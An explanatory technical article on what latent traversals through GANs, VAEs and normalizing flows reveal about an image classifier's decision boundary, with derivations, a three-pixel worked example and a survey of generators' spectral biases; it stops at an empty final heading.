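# What generator latent traversals can and cannot reveal about a vision classifier's decision boundary

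## Classifiers, image generators and latent traversals

An image classifier is a function, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to a class, such as cat or dog, young or old, or one of the ten digits. Reading the network's parameters reveals very little about which properties of a picture determine the output. One way to find out is to change a picture gradually and watch the output. A latent traversal does this with a second network, an image generator, which produces the changed pictures as a sequence that anyone can look at. For example, a face grows older from frame to frame, and at some point the classifier's output switches from "young" to "old".

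### Images as points, and the boundary between classes

A computer stores a picture as a list of brightness values. A greyscale digit from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a list of 784 numbers, or a point in a 784-dimensional space. A colour photograph of 1024 by 1024 pixels is a point in a space of about 3.1 million dimensions. Pixel space is the set of all such points, one for every possible setting of the pixels.

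The classifier is a function f on this space. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and a formula then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. With two classes, a single logit f(x) is enough. It is positive when the prediction is the first class and negative when it is the second, and the probability of the first class is 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))).

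The decision boundary is the set of images at which the predicted class changes. For two classes, this is where f(x) = 0 and each class has a probability of exactly one half. For a small digit classifier with 784 pixel inputs, that equation ordinarily defines a surface of 783 dimensions, which nobody can draw. Researchers can instead find images on either side of it. A change of predicted class between two images is called a flip, and it shows that the boundary lies somewhere between them.

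### Generators and their codes

A generator g turns a short list of numbers, the latent code z, into an image g(z). The handwritten-digit generator used in *Generative Counterfactual Introspection for Explainable Deep Learning* (Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2019) takes ten numbers. Drawing the numbers at random, usually from a standard normal distribution, gives a new image each time, and codes that lie close together give similar images. Most work on traversals uses generative adversarial networks (GANs) or variational autoencoders (VAEs). Newer designs have overtaken both in image quality. *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024), a workshop overview, describes diffusion models as the state of the art.

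Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the GAN as a game between two networks. The discriminator D receives an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training data and not from the generator. Training alternates between adjusting D to tell the two apart and adjusting g so that D fails, and both steps act on the same quantity:

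$$\min_g \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(g(z)))]$$

If both networks could represent any function at all, Goodfellow and colleagues proved, the game would have one solution, at which generated images follow exactly the distribution of the real ones and D outputs one half everywhere. Actual networks fall outside the proof. With them, as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, the objective is nonconvex in the generator's parameters and nonconcave in the discriminator's, so the classical conditions for global convergence do not hold. A GAN can therefore make convincing images and still have missed part of its training data. (The discriminator is a different network from the classifier under study, and a traversal usually has no use for it.)

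The VAE, which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, proposed, has no opponent. An encoder maps each training image x to a small cloud of codes, with a mean and a spread for every coordinate, and a decoder maps a code drawn from that cloud back to an image. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))$$

The first term measures how well the decoder reconstructs x. Under the common Gaussian assumption, it equals the negative squared pixel difference, up to scale and a constant. The second term measures how far q(z|x) is from the standard normal distribution p(z). Without the second term, according to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), training could place each image at its own narrow, distant spot in a "fractured" latent space. That would ruin a traversal, because a traversal steps through the space between those spots.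 After training, the decoder serves as g.

To start a traversal at a particular photograph x, a researcher must find a code z* whose image g(z*) is as close as possible to x. A VAE's encoder supplies a code directly. A standard GAN has no encoder, and Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe the usual remedies in *GAN Inversion*: train an encoder afterwards, search for the code by gradient descent on the difference between g(z) and x, or start that search from an encoder's guess. Encoders are fast but lose detail, sometimes including the person's identity in images of faces. Searching reconstructs the photograph better but takes much more computing, and because the problem is nonconvex, the search may still settle on a poor code. With any of these methods, the traversal starts from a near copy of the photograph, which the classifier may score differently from the original. Comparing f(x)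 with f(g(z*)) before the first step gives some idea of the size of this known confound.

### Four ways to make a traversal

A latent traversal is a series of codes z₀, z₁, z₂, …, together with the image g(z) for each code and the classifier's output f(g(z)). If the output flips, the image after the flip is a counterfactual for the first image, meaning an altered version that the classifier puts in another class. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, a good counterfactual stays close to the original, and the change is meaningful to the person who reads it. An adversarial example also flips the classifier, but through a change too subtle for people to notice. Kirilenko and colleagues concede that the two are hard to tell apart. Much of a generator's appeal is that it seems to rule out adversarial examples in advance, since it should produce only recognizable changes.

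The ways of making a traversal differ in how they choose the next code.

Some traversals move the code in a fixed direction. Goodfellow and colleagues moved in a straight line from the code of one digit to the code of another and printed the images in between. Later researchers looked for directions with a meaning. In the face generators that Xia and colleagues survey, adding more and more of one vector to the code changes a person's age, and adding another changes the smile. In the simplest version, the researcher moves along the smile direction and checks whether the logit changes, and the classifier has no influence on the path. *LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a method that does use the classifier to find directions, by differentiating through the generator and classifier together.

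In the simplest traversal, the researcher changes one number in the latent code and holds the others fixed. This works well if each number controls one recognisable feature, but ordinary GAN or VAE training doesn't ensure that. Cao and colleagues point out that these generators entangle the features that define a class with all the others, so one step may change both a digit's identity and its handwriting style. StylEx leaves an already trained classifier unchanged and uses its output in training the generator. It then searches for single coordinates that change that output.

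**Following the classifier's gradient.** Since both networks are differentiable, one can compute how f(g(z)) responds to each number in z and take a small step towards the target class. The usual objective, in simplified form, is

$$\min_z \; L_{\text{class}}(f(g(z)), \text{target}) + \lambda\, L_{\text{dist}}(g(z_0), g(z))$$

where the first term falls as the classifier moves towards the target class, the second grows as the image departs from its starting point, and λ sets the balance. The early method xGEMs works in this way, and so does the one by Liu and colleagues, who suggest repeating the search with different values of λ to find the smallest change that suffices. Cao and colleagues see two weaknesses. The gradient can shrink to almost nothing when the target class lies far away in the code. And the search typically stops just past the classifier's boundary, so an image that the classifier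 labels 6 may lack key features of a genuine 6.

One approach is to train a generator that takes the classifier's output as an extra input. After training, the researcher keeps the rest of the latent code fixed and changes the requested output from, say, 0.1 to 0.9. This removes the need to search the latent space, but Cao and colleagues note that each new classifier needs a newly trained generator. The classifier's actual output may also differ from the requested one, so the researcher still has to run the classifier on the generated images.

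### Pixel space, data manifold and generator range

However the researcher chooses the codes, the classifier receives only images generated by g. Distinguishing three sets of images helps show what this excludes.

Pixel space contains the other two spaces. The data manifold is the thin region of pixel space near which real images of a given kind lie. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, illustrate how thin it is by noting that someone who kept setting all pixels at random would practically never produce a natural image. Within the region, though, one can always deform a natural image slightly and get another, and describing a position takes far fewer numbers than there are pixels. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) support this with measurements in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*. They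 estimated the dimension of common image datasets and found it very low relative to the pixel count. The manifold is still an idealisation, because nobody has a formula for it and in practice people judge by eye whether an image belongs to it.

The generator range is the set of all images that a given generator g can output. Unlike the manifold, it has an exact definition, because g determines it. Another generator trained on the same photographs will have a different range. Papers often use "manifold" for both sets. The two overlap if training went well, but neither necessarily contains the other.

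A photograph of a church with a large human figure in front of it lies on the data manifold but can be outside the range of a generator trained on church photographs. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) used such a generator to reconstruct photographs like this, and it omitted the figure entirely rather than drawing it badly. To rule out a failure in the search for a latent code, they inverted only the generator's later layers, which can produce everything the whole generator can and possibly more. Anything those layers cannot produce is therefore also outside the whole generator's range.

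Conversely, a continuous generator may have to produce images that never occur in the data. Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh (2018), in *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks*, consider data with only two values, −2 and +2. The codes form one connected space, and a continuous function keeps it connected, so a generator that outputs both values must also output values in between. Similarly, a continuous generator that produces pictures of both birds and cats may have to produce something that is neither on the way from one to the other. Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, proved a theorem about this. If the data form two separate pieces of equal weight and the generator covers both equally, some share of its samples must fall in the gap. The guaranteed minimum share grows with the width of the gap relative to how fast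 the generator's output can change with the code. They name the MNIST digits as a likely example of separate pieces. If they are right, a traversal from a 9 to a 6 passes through shapes that nobody writes, and the classifier's label may well change among those shapes.

An image of uniformly random pixels shows nothing anyone would photograph. If a generator's code has fewer numbers than the image has pixels, the generator almost surely cannot produce the image either, because the generator's outputs take up no volume in pixel space. The classifier still assigns the image a class. Its decision boundary runs through all of pixel space, including the vast part that contains neither real nor generated images.

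### An early claim about the boundary

Liu and colleagues trained a digit classifier that reached 99.10% accuracy on the MNIST test images. They then started from a picture of a 9 and followed the gradient through a GAN's ten-number latent code towards other digits. They write that searching pixel space directly leads to an adversarial example, whereas a GAN "guarantees" that the search explores the manifold of all possible meaningful images. They therefore say the edits give "valuable insights regarding classifier decision boundary" by showing which patterns lie between two classes of digits and which changes are most likely to alter the prediction.

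That guarantee holds only if every image in the generator's range is meaningful and every meaningful image is in the range. The gap between separate classes is evidence against the first condition, and the missing church visitors are evidence against the second. Neither refutes the claim outright, since a generator might leave out only what the classifier ignores. But such a sequence can be hard to interpret. In one of their own results, the image first turned into a 0 on the way from 9 to 2, and again on the way from 9 to 6. Perhaps the classifier's regions in pixel space are arranged like that, but it is just as possible that the generator's zeros happen to lie between those codes.

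Liu and colleagues make a better case with their experiment on faces. They took a classifier that sorts celebrity photographs into young and old, and a generator whose input includes named attributes such as hair colour, baldness and glasses. They locked the young/old attribute and let the search change the other twelve. For all three women whose results they show, the path from "young" to "old" added eyeglasses. They then checked the training photographs and found glasses much more common among people labelled old, so the traversal had pointed to a regularity that the classifier could well have learned. It could only do so because the generator could add glasses; it would have missed any cue the generator couldn't draw, however heavily the classifier relied on it. The flips also occurred on generated faces, which leaves open how far adding glasses would change the output on a real photograph.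 More generally, a traversal tests the classifier f only on generated images g(z), so it remains to be settled how much the results reveal about its behaviour on real ones.

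## Which part of the decision boundary a traversal can reach

A traversal runs the classifier f only on images made by the generator g, so the function under study is the composition f∘g, which takes a latent code as input. The classifier has D inputs, one for each pixel value, while f∘g has k inputs, one for each latent number, and k is usually far smaller than D. A little calculus shows which properties of f carry over to f∘g.

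### Where the boundary meets the generator range

A traversal can reach the points on the decision boundary that the generator can produce, and no others. The boundary is the set of images x where f(x) = 0. A traversal only visits generated images g(z), and f(g(z)) = 0 exactly when g(z) is on the boundary.

Counting dimensions shows roughly how small this intersection is. The digit classifier's boundary ordinarily has 783 dimensions. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) proves that the range of a generator with a ten-number code has at most ten dimensions, although some other functions of ten numbers fill more. Requiring f(g(z)) = 0 removes one degree of freedom, which usually leaves nine dimensions. A single traversal follows a curve through the code space and normally meets this nine-dimensional set at isolated points.

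Each of those points is part of the boundary. If both networks are continuous, a flip between two codes means that the line between them contains such a point, so a flip is reliable evidence about f near one generated image. A traversal without a flip is much weaker evidence, because the whole generator range may lie on one side of B. In that case, no path through the latent space changes the prediction, even if a tiny change that takes an image outside the range would.

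### What the chain rule removes

Let J be the generator's Jacobian at z, a matrix with D rows and k columns. Column j gives the change in each pixel when the jth latent number increases slightly. The columns span the tangent space of the range at g(z), which is the set of directions in which the image can start to move without leaving the range. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) states that this description is exact if g is smooth and J has rank k everywhere. The range is then a smooth k-dimensional surface, though it may cross itself.

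By the chain rule, the gradient that a traversal can follow is

$$\nabla_z (f\circ g)(z) = J^\top \nabla f(g(z))$$

Now split the classifier's gradient ∇f into a part v∥ that lies in the tangent space and a part v⊥ perpendicular to it. Each entry of J^T v⊥ is the inner product of v⊥ with one column of J, and v⊥ is perpendicular to all the columns, so every entry is zero. This leaves

$$J^\top \nabla f = J^\top v_\parallel$$

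The latent gradient does not depend on how strongly the logit responds to changes along v⊥. If all of ∇f is perpendicular to the range, the latent gradient is zero and a traversal that follows it cannot start. Cao and colleagues attribute vanishing gradients to a target class that is far away in the code. In this case, the target class could be very close, but in a direction the generator cannot move.

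A small step of size η along the latent gradient changes the image as follows, to first order:

$$g(z + \eta J^\top \nabla f) \approx g(z) + \eta\, J J^\top \nabla f$$

The matrix JJ^T removes v⊥ and rescales what remains. If the singular value decomposition of J is UΣV^T, then JJ^T = UΣ²U^T. Each column of U is a direction in pixel space, and the matching entry σ of Σ measures how far the image moves in that direction per unit change in the code. The step multiplies the classifier's gradient in that direction by σ². Suppose the same change in code moves a face generator's output three times as far along the hair direction as along the glasses direction, and the logit is equally sensitive to both. The first step then changes the hair nine times as much as the glasses. So even among cues the generator can draw, how much a traversal changes each one depends on the generator's sensitivities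 as well as the classifier's.

Zaher and colleagues describe an earlier method that corrects the rescaling. In its simplest form, it multiplies the latent gradient by the inverse of J^T J, so the image moves along J(J^T J)⁻¹J^T∇f, which is exactly v∥. They object that this method measures change by pixel distance, which matches human perception poorly, and they build their own measure from the internal features of vision models trained to resist adversarial changes. Whichever measure is used, the classifier enters the calculation through J^T∇f, so none of these methods recovers v⊥.

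### Why traversals do not identify the classifier

Two classifiers that agree on the generator range produce identical traversals, including traversals that use no gradient. This is more general than the argument about gradients, which concerns single steps.

To prove this, suppose classifiers f₁ and f₂ satisfy f₁(x) = f₂(x) for every x in M. Since g(z) is in M for every code z, f₁(g(z)) and f₂(g(z)) are the same function of z and have the same gradient everywhere. If both traversals start at the same code z₀, a rule that computes the next code from the logits, these gradients, the generated images or a direction fixed in advance gives the same z₁ for both. Repeating the argument at each later code shows that the codes, images and logits agree throughout. If the rule involves chance, this holds for the same random draws.

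The proof places no limit on how much the classifiers differ elsewhere. Given any f₁, define

$$f_2(x) = f_1(x)\,\bigl(1 - c\,\mathrm{dist}(x, M)^2\bigr)$$

where dist(x, M) is the distance from x to the generator range and c is a positive number. On M the distance is zero and the classifiers agree. Away from M, f₂ has the opposite sign to f₁ as soon as c exceeds 1/dist(x, M)². Take a test set of photographs, none of which the generator can reproduce exactly or to arbitrary precision. With a large enough c, the two classifiers disagree on every photograph in the set and still agree on every image that the generator can make.

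Nobody would train such a classifier on purpose, but the construction shows that agreement on generated images implies nothing about photographs without a further assumption. One such assumption is that every photograph is close to a generated image and the logit changes slowly between the two, in which case the classifier must give both nearly the same score. A researcher can check this only by running the classifier on the photographs. Comparing f(x) with f(g(z*)) before the first step does this for one photograph, so it can distinguish classifiers that the traversal cannot. The proof also doesn't cover methods that train the generator on the classifier's outputs for real photographs, because f₁ and f₂ would then lead to different generators.

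### An example with three pixels

Consider images with only three pixels. Let x₁ stand for shape, x₂ for texture, and x₃ for a direction in which real images never vary, so that every real image has x₃ = 0. The classifier computes

$$f(x) = x_1 + 4x_2 + 20x_3$$

and the generator has a one-number code, with g(z) = (z, 0, 0). It can draw any shape but no texture. Actual generators leave out fine detail in less absolute ways, which are easier to judge once this simple case is clear.

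The real image (1, 0.5, 0) has a logit of 1 + 2 = 3. The closest image in the generator range is (1, 0, 0), with a logit of 1, so the starting copy loses two thirds of the original logit. The Jacobian is the single column (1, 0, 0), and the classifier's gradient is (1, 4, 20). The latent gradient J^T∇f is 1, which leaves out the texture weight of 4 and the third weight of 20. Moving towards the negative class, the traversal reduces z from 1 to 0 and crosses the boundary there, at distance 1 from the copy. The classifier weights texture four times as heavily as shape, but a viewer who sees only the shape fade until the prediction flips would naturally conclude that the classifier tells the classes apart by shape.

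For a linear logit, the distance from an image to the boundary is the absolute value of the logit divided by the length of its gradient. Within the data manifold, only x₁ and x₂ can change, so the distance from the real image is 3/√17. In pixel space, all three coordinates can change, so the distance is 3/√417.

| Search | Starting image | Crossing point | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent traversal | Copy (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 1 |
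| Nearest crossing on the data manifold | Real image (1, 0.5, 0) | (0.824, −0.206, 0) | 0.728 |
| Nearest crossing in pixel space | Real image (1, 0.5, 0) | (0.993, 0.471, −0.144) | 0.147 |

The nearest crossing on the data manifold changes texture four times as much as shape. The nearest crossing in pixel space mostly changes x₃ and barely changes texture or shape. The traversal's edit, which reduces x₁ by 1, does not change the real image's predicted class. It turns (1, 0.5, 0) into (0, 0.5, 0), which has a logit of 2.

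If the texture weight changes from +4 to −4, the traversal stays exactly the same, because every generated image has x₂ = 0. But the real image's logit becomes 1 − 2 = −1, so the classifier now assigns it to the other class. If shape and texture varied independently across real images, each with a standard normal distribution, the classifiers with texture weights +4 and −4 would disagree on about 84% of them.

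A traversal is misleading in a different way when the classifier ignores shape and depends entirely on texture. With f(x) = 4x₂ + 1, every generated image has a logit of 1 and the latent gradient is zero. The output stays constant as the shapes grow and shrink, so the classifier looks very stable.

### Generators that lose no information

The derivation so far assumes that the code has fewer numbers than the image has pixels. A normalizing flow does not meet this assumption, because it is a generator with as many latent numbers as pixels. It can also be run backwards, so every image x has exactly one code g⁻¹(x). *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2024) proposes following the gradient through such a flow and derives how this changes the images.

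Because a flow is invertible, f∘g retains all the information in f. To find the classifier's logit for any photograph, one computes the photograph's code and evaluates f∘g there. The Jacobian is square and invertible, so J^T∇f is zero only where ∇f is zero. Dombrowski and colleagues stress that this change of coordinates loses no information, unlike existing ways of making counterfactuals.

The images in the traversal still show very little of the perpendicular part, because they move along JJ^T∇f. Dombrowski and colleagues model the data as a thin layer of thickness δ around the data manifold. They prove that if the flow's distribution is close enough to that of the data, the entries of JJ^T for directions perpendicular to the manifold go to zero as δ does. This happens because the latent codes follow a normal distribution, which has a maximum density, and a well-trained flow must put nearly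 all of this probability inside the layer. As the layer gets thinner, the flow has to compress the code space more strongly in the perpendicular directions, so a change of code hardly moves the image in those directions.

In the three-pixel example, a flow fitted to data of thickness about 0.01 might be g(z) = (z₁, z₂, 0.01z₃). The latent gradient is then (1, 4, 0.2), which still includes the third weight, reduced from 20 to 0.2. The image moves along (1, 4, 0.002), where the third component is 10,000 times smaller than the original weight. Following this gradient from (1, 0.5, 0), the traversal crosses the boundary after a distance of about 0.726. This is almost the same as the distance to the nearest crossing on the data manifold and about five times the distance to the nearest crossing in pixel space. A researcher who knows J could undo the compression and recover the full gradient (1,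 4, 20), but would not learn it by looking at the images.

Dombrowski and colleagues want this suppression because it steers the search towards counterfactuals and away from adversarial examples. They compare the two kinds of image in experiments on digits, faces and chest X-rays. But the suppression is a drawback for someone who wants to know where the whole boundary lies.

Flows are also computationally demanding because every layer must be as large as the image, which limits their use at high resolution. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore extend the method to autoencoders and GANs, with weaker guarantees. An autoencoder's encoder inverts its generator only on the data manifold, and only if training is perfect and the code has exactly as many dimensions as the data. Otherwise the autoencoder loses information. With a GAN, inversion is uncertain even if training is perfect, because several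 codes may give the same image.

For these generators, Dombrowski and colleagues prove a second theorem, in which the perpendicular entries of JJ^T again vanish as the layer becomes thin. One assumption is that the generator's range contains the whole data manifold. The church generator that left out human figures violates this assumption, as does g(z) = (z, 0, 0). The theorem shows that a traversal will not drift off the data manifold, but it assumes rather than shows that the traversal can reach every part of the manifold.

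Zaher and colleagues dispute even the narrower conclusion for high-resolution images. They argue that plain gradient steps in latent space treat a curved geometry as flat, and that the images often stray off the manifold. The disagreement is partly about terms, because Zaher and colleagues define the manifold as the set of images g(z), which no latent step can leave. A latent step can still reach an image in the generator's range that no longer looks real. The theorem does not exclude this in practice, since it describes a limit of ever thinner data and a first-order image step, while actual searches take many finite steps through imperfect generators.

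### Would a perfect generator solve the problem?

A better generator can close the texture gap. Suppose the generator range coincides exactly with the data manifold, as it does for g(z) = (z₁, z₂, 0) in the three-pixel example. This generator reproduces the real image (1, 0.5, 0) without error, and the copy has the correct logit of 3. The latent gradient is (1, 4), so the traversal shows that texture has four times the weight of shape, and it crosses the boundary at distance 0.728. The classifiers with weights +4 and −4 now give different traversals.

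Even here the pictures can mislead, because generators with the same range can produce different traversals. With g(z) = (z₁, 0.1z₂, 0), the generator can still produce every real image, but texture changes only slightly with the code. The image now moves along (1, 0.04, 0) and travels a distance of 2.59 before it crosses the boundary, changing shape 25 times as much as texture. A viewer would again conclude that the classifier relies on shape. Multiplying the latent gradient by the inverse of J^T J avoids this error by correcting the image direction to (1, 4, 0).

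No traversal of a perfect generator can move in the third direction, because all real images have x₃ = 0 and a perfect generator produces only images that can occur. Changing the classifier's weight on x₃ would therefore leave every traversal the same, but it would change the distance in pixel space from the real image to the nearest boundary crossing. That distance would be 0.728 with a weight of 0, 0.147 with a weight of 20, and 0.003 with a weight of 1,000.

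*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) shows why ordinary testing would not reveal a weight of 20 in a direction where the data have no variance. One can tilt a linear classifier's boundary along such a direction by almost any amount without changing how the classifier labels the data, but the boundary comes closer to the images as it tilts. In the example, the weight of 20 tilts the boundary about 78 degrees from the one that ignores x₃.

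Training does not remove such a tilt either. When gradient descent adjusts a linear classifier, each training image changes the weights in proportion to its own pixel values. All the images have x₃ = 0, so the third weight keeps its random initial value. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that something similar happens in a small neural network. They trained only the first of two layers, on data confined to a flat subspace, and each neuron's weights perpendicular to that subspace stayed as they were at the start. For an image on the subspace that activates k of the m neurons, the perpendicular part of the gradient has, with high probability, a length of at least

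$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

where d is the number of pixels and ℓ is the number of perpendicular directions. The fewer dimensions the data occupy, the larger this bound becomes.

A large gradient does not guarantee that the boundary is nearby, as Melamed and colleagues point out, so they also proved that a small perpendicular change can flip the prediction. That theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d), which is hard to satisfy at realistic sizes. They report that 153 directions account for 95% of the variance in MNIST. If the remaining 631 of 784 count as perpendicular, the condition holds only for networks of up to three neurons. The theorem is therefore good evidence that the mechanism exists, but it is a poor guide to how large the effect is in practical classifiers. Training with smaller initial weights or a penalty on large weights also makes the network more robust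 to perpendicular changes.

In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) trained a VAE on handwritten digits, used its decoder to generate 32-by-32 images from ten-number codes, and trained a classifier on those images. This makes the decoder close to the perfect generator of the objection. They then calculated what fraction of the length of the classifier's gradient lies in the tangent space of the decoder's range. The fraction was 0.31 on average, compared with about 0.1 for a random direction. (In the three-pixel example with a perfect generator, it is 0.20.) At 0.31, the part of the gradient perpendicular to the tangent space has 95% of the length of the whole gradient. So a traversal through the decoder that made the training data would still leave out most of the classifier's local sensitivity.

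Better accuracy will not necessarily change this. In the same experiment, the gradient lined up with the tangent space early in training, then turned away from it as the classifier fitted the labels more closely. Bordt and colleagues also constructed a classification problem on which a classifier makes no test errors, even though its gradient is perpendicular to the data manifold for almost half of the images. Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on images altered to fool it, raised the average fraction from 0.31 to 0.68. At 0.68, the perpendicular part still has 73% of the gradient's length.

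One can argue that the perpendicular gradient does not belong in an explanation. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, regard it as essentially random because the training data do not determine it, and they show how easily someone could abuse it. In one example, a bank scores loan applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank then adds taxes paid as an input, which are always 40% of income, and adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score. The added term is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes, but the gradient now has such large weights on income and taxes that gender seems irrelevant. Anders and colleagues similarly retrained image classifiers so that the gradient formed a picture of the number 42, which changed the accuracy by about 0.2 percent.

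They project the gradient onto the tangent space of the data manifold, where two classifiers that agree on the data must have the same gradient. A traversal through a perfect generator needs no projection because it already stays on the manifold. It would change only what can vary among applicants, so it would reveal the bank's reliance on gender but not that anyone had tampered with the classifier.

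Whether the third direction matters therefore depends on which images the classifier receives. For clean photographs like those it was trained on, x₃ is always zero, so its weight has no effect. A new camera, a different compression method or a deliberate attack can produce images where x₃ is not zero. In the example, setting the third pixel of (1, 0.5, 0) to −0.16 lowers the logit from 3 to −0.2 and flips the prediction, and no traversal through the perfect generator contains that image.

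## What GANs and VAEs leave out of the images they make

What a generator leaves out of its images depends on its architecture and training objective. Most of the evidence concerns fine detail, which researchers describe in terms of spatial frequency.

### Spatial frequency and the power spectrum

Any greyscale image is a sum of waves. Each wave is a pattern of light and dark stripes with its own direction, spacing and strength, and its spatial frequency is the number of cycles per pixel. Along a row of pixels the maximum is 1/2, because a light stripe and a dark stripe need at least one pixel each. Low frequencies carry overall shapes and shading, and high frequencies carry sharp edges, hair and the weave of cloth. The same object can have different frequencies at different resolutions. *Spatial Frequency Bias in Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Khayatkhoei and Elgammal, 2020)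 gives the example of a bird whose feathers alternate between white and black 64 times across the picture. The feathers have a frequency of 1/2 in a picture 128 pixels wide, but only 1/16 in one 1,024 pixels wide.

The power spectrum gives the squared strength of each wave. Researchers usually average it over all directions to get a single curve of power against frequency f. For natural photographs, the curve falls roughly as f^(−α), with α close to 2, so a wave with ten times the frequency has about a hundredth the power. Fine detail therefore accounts for very little of the variation in pixel values, so a generator can get it badly wrong while most of its pixels are nearly right.

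### Why a VAE blurs

A VAE's reconstruction loss is usually the squared pixel error. Suppose a photograph shows a shirt with stripes one pixel wide and, given the latent code, each pixel is equally likely to be +1 or −1. If the decoder outputs 0, the squared error is always 1. If it outputs +1, the error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which averages 2. Training therefore pushes every pixel towards 0, and the stripes turn into an even grey. In general, the output with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the images that fit the code, and an average of many sharp textures is smooth.

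The code could record where the stripes are, but the second term of the VAE's objective makes that information costly. Take a single wave whose strength varies across images with variance s, and let σ² be the noise variance that the decoder assumes. If the strengths follow a normal distribution and the encoder wastes no information, reconstructing the wave with an average squared error e costs

$$\frac{e}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{s}{e}, \qquad e \le s$$

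The first part is the reconstruction error, and the second is the smallest possible KL term. When s is larger than σ², the loss is lowest at e = σ², so the code records the wave somewhat imprecisely. When s is smaller than σ², the loss is lowest at e = s, so the code contains no information about the wave and the decoder outputs the wave's average.

Since power falls with frequency, this produces a cut-off. If α is 2 and a wave at 0.05 cycles per pixel has a variance of 25σ², the VAE drops everything above 0.25 cycles per pixel. Actual VAEs and photographs don't satisfy these assumptions exactly, so the cut-off is less sharp. But the calculation shows that whether a pattern survives depends on its strength in the pixels. A faint pattern that determines the classifier's output is as likely to disappear as an equally faint one that has no effect on it.

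Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021), in *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, found a related weakness in a generator with no KL term. They trained it to reproduce ten images from ten fixed codes, with squared pixel error as the only loss. They built the images from two equally strong groups of waves, at about 10% and 80% of the maximum frequency. Whatever its design, the generator matched the spectrum poorly between the two groups, where there was little power and errors added almost nothing to the loss.

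### High frequencies in GANs

A GAN has no squared-error term, and its discriminator can reject the grey shirt because no real striped shirt looks like that. So GAN images are sharper than those of a basic VAE, but they have their own spectral defects.

Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, traced one defect, incorrect high-frequency content, to upsampling. A convolutional generator starts with a small grid of numbers and enlarges it repeatedly, usually doubling its width each time. Transposed convolution does this by inserting zeros between the existing values and then applying a small learned filter. The zeros create copies of the low-frequency spectrum at high frequencies, and the filter has to remove these copies. Interpolation instead fills the gaps by averaging neighbouring values, which weakens high frequencies. To isolate the effect, Durall and colleagues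 halved the size of real images and trained a network with one upsampling step to restore them. Transposed convolution added high-frequency noise, while interpolation left too little high-frequency content.

They then trained four kinds of GAN, all with transposed convolutions, on CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs. None reproduced the photographs' spectrum. A simple classifier given only the averaged spectrum distinguished real from generated faces with 100% accuracy after training on 80% of a 2,000-image sample. This shows that typical generated faces differ from typical photographs, but it doesn't prove that the generators cannot produce a face with the correct spectrum. Some unusual code might produce one, though an ordinary traversal is unlikely to reach it.

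Khayatkhoei and Elgammal proposed a different cause. A 5-by-5 filter has only 25 weights, far too few to set its response to every frequency independently. For a k-by-k filter in a layer d pixels wide, with independent initial weights, they derived the correlation between its responses to two diagonally adjacent frequencies:

$$\frac{\sin^2(\pi k/d)}{k^2\sin^2(\pi/d)}$$

With k = 5, the correlation is 0.23 in a layer 8 pixels wide and 0.995 in one 128 pixels wide. Every layer can shape the low frequencies, but only the last, widest layers can directly control the high ones. The generator is therefore most constrained in the layers that produce the finest detail.

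Khayatkhoei and Elgammal tested this by multiplying the pixels of each training photograph by +1 and −1 in a checkerboard pattern, which swaps the high and low frequencies without losing information and is easy to undo. After training, they swapped the generated images back and compared them with the photographs using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, where lower is better. On CelebA, training on the altered photographs raised the FID of StyleGAN2, then a state-of-the-art generator, from 6.08 to 343.57. The FID of WGAN-GP, an older design, rose from 20.97 to 328.72, but Progressive GAN's rose only from 8.66 to 23.12, so the effect depends heavily on the architecture. When they built the swap into StyleGAN2's generator, its FID on the altered photographs fell to 7.17. Since this changed only the generator, they concluded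 that the discriminator was not the main problem.

Schwarz and colleagues tested the discriminator without a generator. They adjusted the pixels of ten images directly, using the discriminator's training signal. With the two equally strong groups of waves, the low and high frequencies improved at about the same pace, and the remaining errors were at frequencies with little power. They concluded that discriminators provide a poor training signal for weak patterns, whatever their frequency. In photographs, the weak patterns are mostly high-frequency ones.

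The strength of the high frequencies can explain why the two studies seem to disagree. Swapping the frequencies makes the high ones strong, so a discriminator can detect errors in them and a suitable generator can correct those errors. The high frequencies are weak in ordinary photographs, so the discriminator gives poor feedback, even to a generator that could use it.

### Whether the defect is inherent

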